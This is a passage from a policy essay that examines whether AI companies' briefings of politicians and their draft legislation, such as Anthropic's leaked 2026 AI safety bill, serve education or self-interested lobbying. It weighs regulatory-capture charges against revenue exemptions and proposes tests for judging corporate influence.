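| The same, and the office moves ten more of its own hours to AI | 60 | 70 |

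An office that receives unconditional help and keeps its old priorities spends most of the time it saves on other issues. Matched help benefits the office only if it works on AI too, so it can draw staff away from other issues. Hall and Deardorff think matched help is closer to real lobbying, because a lobbyist cannot introduce an amendment or win over colleagues without the legislator's effort.

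Anthropic did something very similar in the autumn of 2026, when it gave a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what its proposals would look like as legislation. Writing a bill takes a lot of staff time, and an office that receives a draft can start much further along.

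The theory fits candidate briefings less well. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to use persuasion mainly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Many candidates do have weak views on AI, but a presidential candidate in 2027 may have no vote to cast. Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to help their strongest allies, especially those with power over a bill, and mostly to ignore the undecided. Anthropic's promise to brief every serious candidate doesn't fit that prediction. Either the company hopes to change minds on a new subject, or its program will narrow to friendly campaigns. A list of the candidates briefed by late 2028 would help show which.

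On this account, education and influence can be the same act. Suppose a senator who already favours safety audits accepts an accurate briefing and a well-drafted amendment. The senator learns something, keeps the same opinion and does nothing improper. But audits now get staff time that might have gone to rural hospitals, whose supporters could not afford to send a draft. In Hall and Deardorff's words, "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised". This supports the claim that company help shifts what politicians work on, but it is much less certain whether that help also makes the resulting laws worse. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists the size of such distortions among the field's main unanswered questions.

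### When a company asks for rules that bind it

Anthropic asks for laws that would restrict Anthropic, which makes its motives harder to read. The first reason it gives is competition, since a developer that delays a model for testing can lose customers to one that does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that this commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic at first asked mainly for transparency, but by July 2026 it considered that insufficient and wanted governments to be able to slow or block dangerous models. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded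 evaluators voluntarily.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He was reacting to a talk in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

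The economic part of the charge is that frightened voters demand rules, rules cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only about 0.14% of Anthropic's, which was running at $7 billion a year at the time. Some evidence for this effect comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that when it took effect in 2018, websites dropped small technology suppliers more readily than large ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17% within a week, though most of the increase had faded by the end of the year.

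The main reply is that revenue thresholds can exempt small companies. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The start-up in the example would pay nothing under this exemption. A company that wanted to use the law to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to ask the state to exempt them.

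Even with the threshold, larger companies keep some advantage. In the example, a rival with revenue just over $500 million would pay 2% of it, about fourteen times the share Anthropic would pay. Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That argument applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but not to those that train competing models.

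Sacks renewed the charge when the draft bill leaked in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold. The EU uses the same threshold, but SB 53's is ten times as high. Sacks allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so on this point the two sides disagree mostly about which companies the rules should cover. A revenue exemption like California's would address much of his objection.

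404 Media added that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks about self-serving warnings. But it said he and Musk had found a better way to shape the rules in their favour, by working for the president. Their interests, like Anthropic's, are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

Other critics want regulation but object to Anthropic's part in writing it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to reject rules but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Whether Anthropic gained from a law would depend on the details, because the leader would stay in front if the law slowed every company equally, but the others could catch up if it slowed only the most advanced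 models.

The leaked draft gave these critics some evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

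Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were angry and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

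Cimino replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answered that when a company circulates a bill, congressional offices will treat it as the company's request. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to. That may clear him of saying one thing in public and another in private, but it also means that members of Congress received a bill in Anthropic's name that its chief executive had not read.

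Sacks thought the draft too broad, and safety advocates thought it too weak. Both could be right, because a law can impose paperwork on many companies while setting a very high bar for stopping any of them. Anthropic's support for exempting small companies counts against the theory that it wants to shut out newcomers. The draft fits better with a different self-interested motive, accepting moderate rules partly to avoid harsher ones, though it could also reflect a cautious guess about what Congress would pass.

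Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His clearest example in the 2025 statement is its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, which he says cost it significant revenue, though he gives no figure. The refusal supports Anthropic's campaign for export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors, so it is not clearly against the company's interest, despite the lost revenue.

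### The case for one light national standard

People who want one light national standard say it would help innovation, and they have financial interests too. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the largest donors to Leading the Future, invest in many AI companies. The argument for such a standard combines two separate ideas, that rules should be national and that they should be light, but a national standard could also be strict. Anthropic's Amodei also prefers one federal approach to many state laws, but in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

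A single standard saves the most money where state laws conflict. The best-known laws on frontier AI conflict less than you would expect from the slogan about fifty rulebooks, since New York rewrote its law to follow California's. Supporters also usually make the argument on behalf of start-ups, but both states already exempt most start-ups from the main duties. Overriding those two laws would mainly help companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The case for a single standard is stronger for state laws on subjects such as hiring software and deepfakes, which can affect a company with five employees.

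Light rules reduce costs now, but they could slow innovation later if an accident turned customers against AI or led Congress to pass harsher rules. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and most leading American developers are still based in California, but researchers can't observe what the same companies would have built without it. A light standard may also be a form of regulatory capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 feared that industry influence would produce weak rules rather than strict ones.

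Sacks wants product liability, instead of an approval regime, to discipline developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Each company would choose its own precautions and pay for the harm its products caused. This could work well for ordinary harms, but it works less well for the disasters that Anthropic warns about, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets. It also fits poorly with the demand for one rulebook, since product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The EU has chosen to have both the AI Act and stricter liability rules, which begin to apply on 9 December 2026.

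Sacks told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", as reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Supporters of light rules make their own alarming forecast that state regulation will hand the lead to China. Amodei replied in his 2025 statement that selling advanced chips to China is a much greater danger than a state law that covers only the largest companies. His argument suits Anthropic, and the forecast about China suits investors who want fewer rules.

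### Tests an observer could apply

Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to look at how a company conducts its briefings and lobbying. The table applies five questions to what Anthropic and OpenAI had done by early December 2026.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the material public? | Partly | Partly |
| Would rivals accept it as fair? | Unknown for briefings; critics on both sides rejected the draft bill | Unknown |
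| Is it separate from political giving? | No | Yes for company money; less clearly for its president's |
| Do independent experts get equal time? | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Does the company argue against its own interest? | Sometimes, with possible benefits to itself | Occasionally, with possible benefits to itself |

Publishing the material is the easiest test to pass, because a company could post its slides after each round of meetings. Anthropic publishes its policy framework and Amodei's essays. But it circulated the draft bill in confidence, and the bill limited the power to block a model more tightly than a reader of the company's July announcement would have expected. OpenAI has published its position on political giving and its proposals to the White House. Neither company routinely publishes what its executives tell politicians in private.

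To test whether rivals would accept a briefing as fair, a company could send its slides to a competitor that wants different rules and ask for corrections. Meta would probably accept most of Anthropic's account of how models work but object to its case for audits. A candidate could use those objections to tell the facts from the advocacy. The developers can agree on more than their lobbying suggests, since executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the September accord, which calls for outside auditors.

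Anthropic's setup fails the test on giving because one employee has both jobs. The company could fix this by having someone else manage the PAC. OpenAI, which says it gives no company money to candidates or super PACs, does better. But a candidate who has heard about Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future may not distinguish Brockman's money from OpenAI's.

Neither company has announced that it will bring independent experts to its meetings with politicians. Anthropic's embedded evaluators examine its models, not its briefings, but Amodei describes their access as similar to an employee's. If Anthropic let them speak freely to candidates, someone outside the company could confirm or dispute facts that only a developer would otherwise know.

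The hardest test to apply is whether a company argues against its own interest, because a determined critic can find a selfish motive for almost anything. If every concession counts as strategy, no evidence could clear the company of acting from self-interest. It is fairer to decide in advance what would pass the test, such as a position that hurts the company more than its rivals and brings it no obvious benefit.

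Anthropic's support for exempting smaller developers from SB 53 comes close to advice against its own interest, though the exemption also made the bill easier to pass. Its refusal to accept some military uses of Claude cost it more, but that was a dispute with a customer rather than advice to a politician. OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315, which makes audits compulsory, counts in its favour, though the company also hoped other states would pass matching laws.

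Without waiting for the companies to change, a campaign can ask for the slides in advance and invite a rival developer and an academic critic to the same session. It can also ask the company's staff which rule they think is right but would rather not have to follow.
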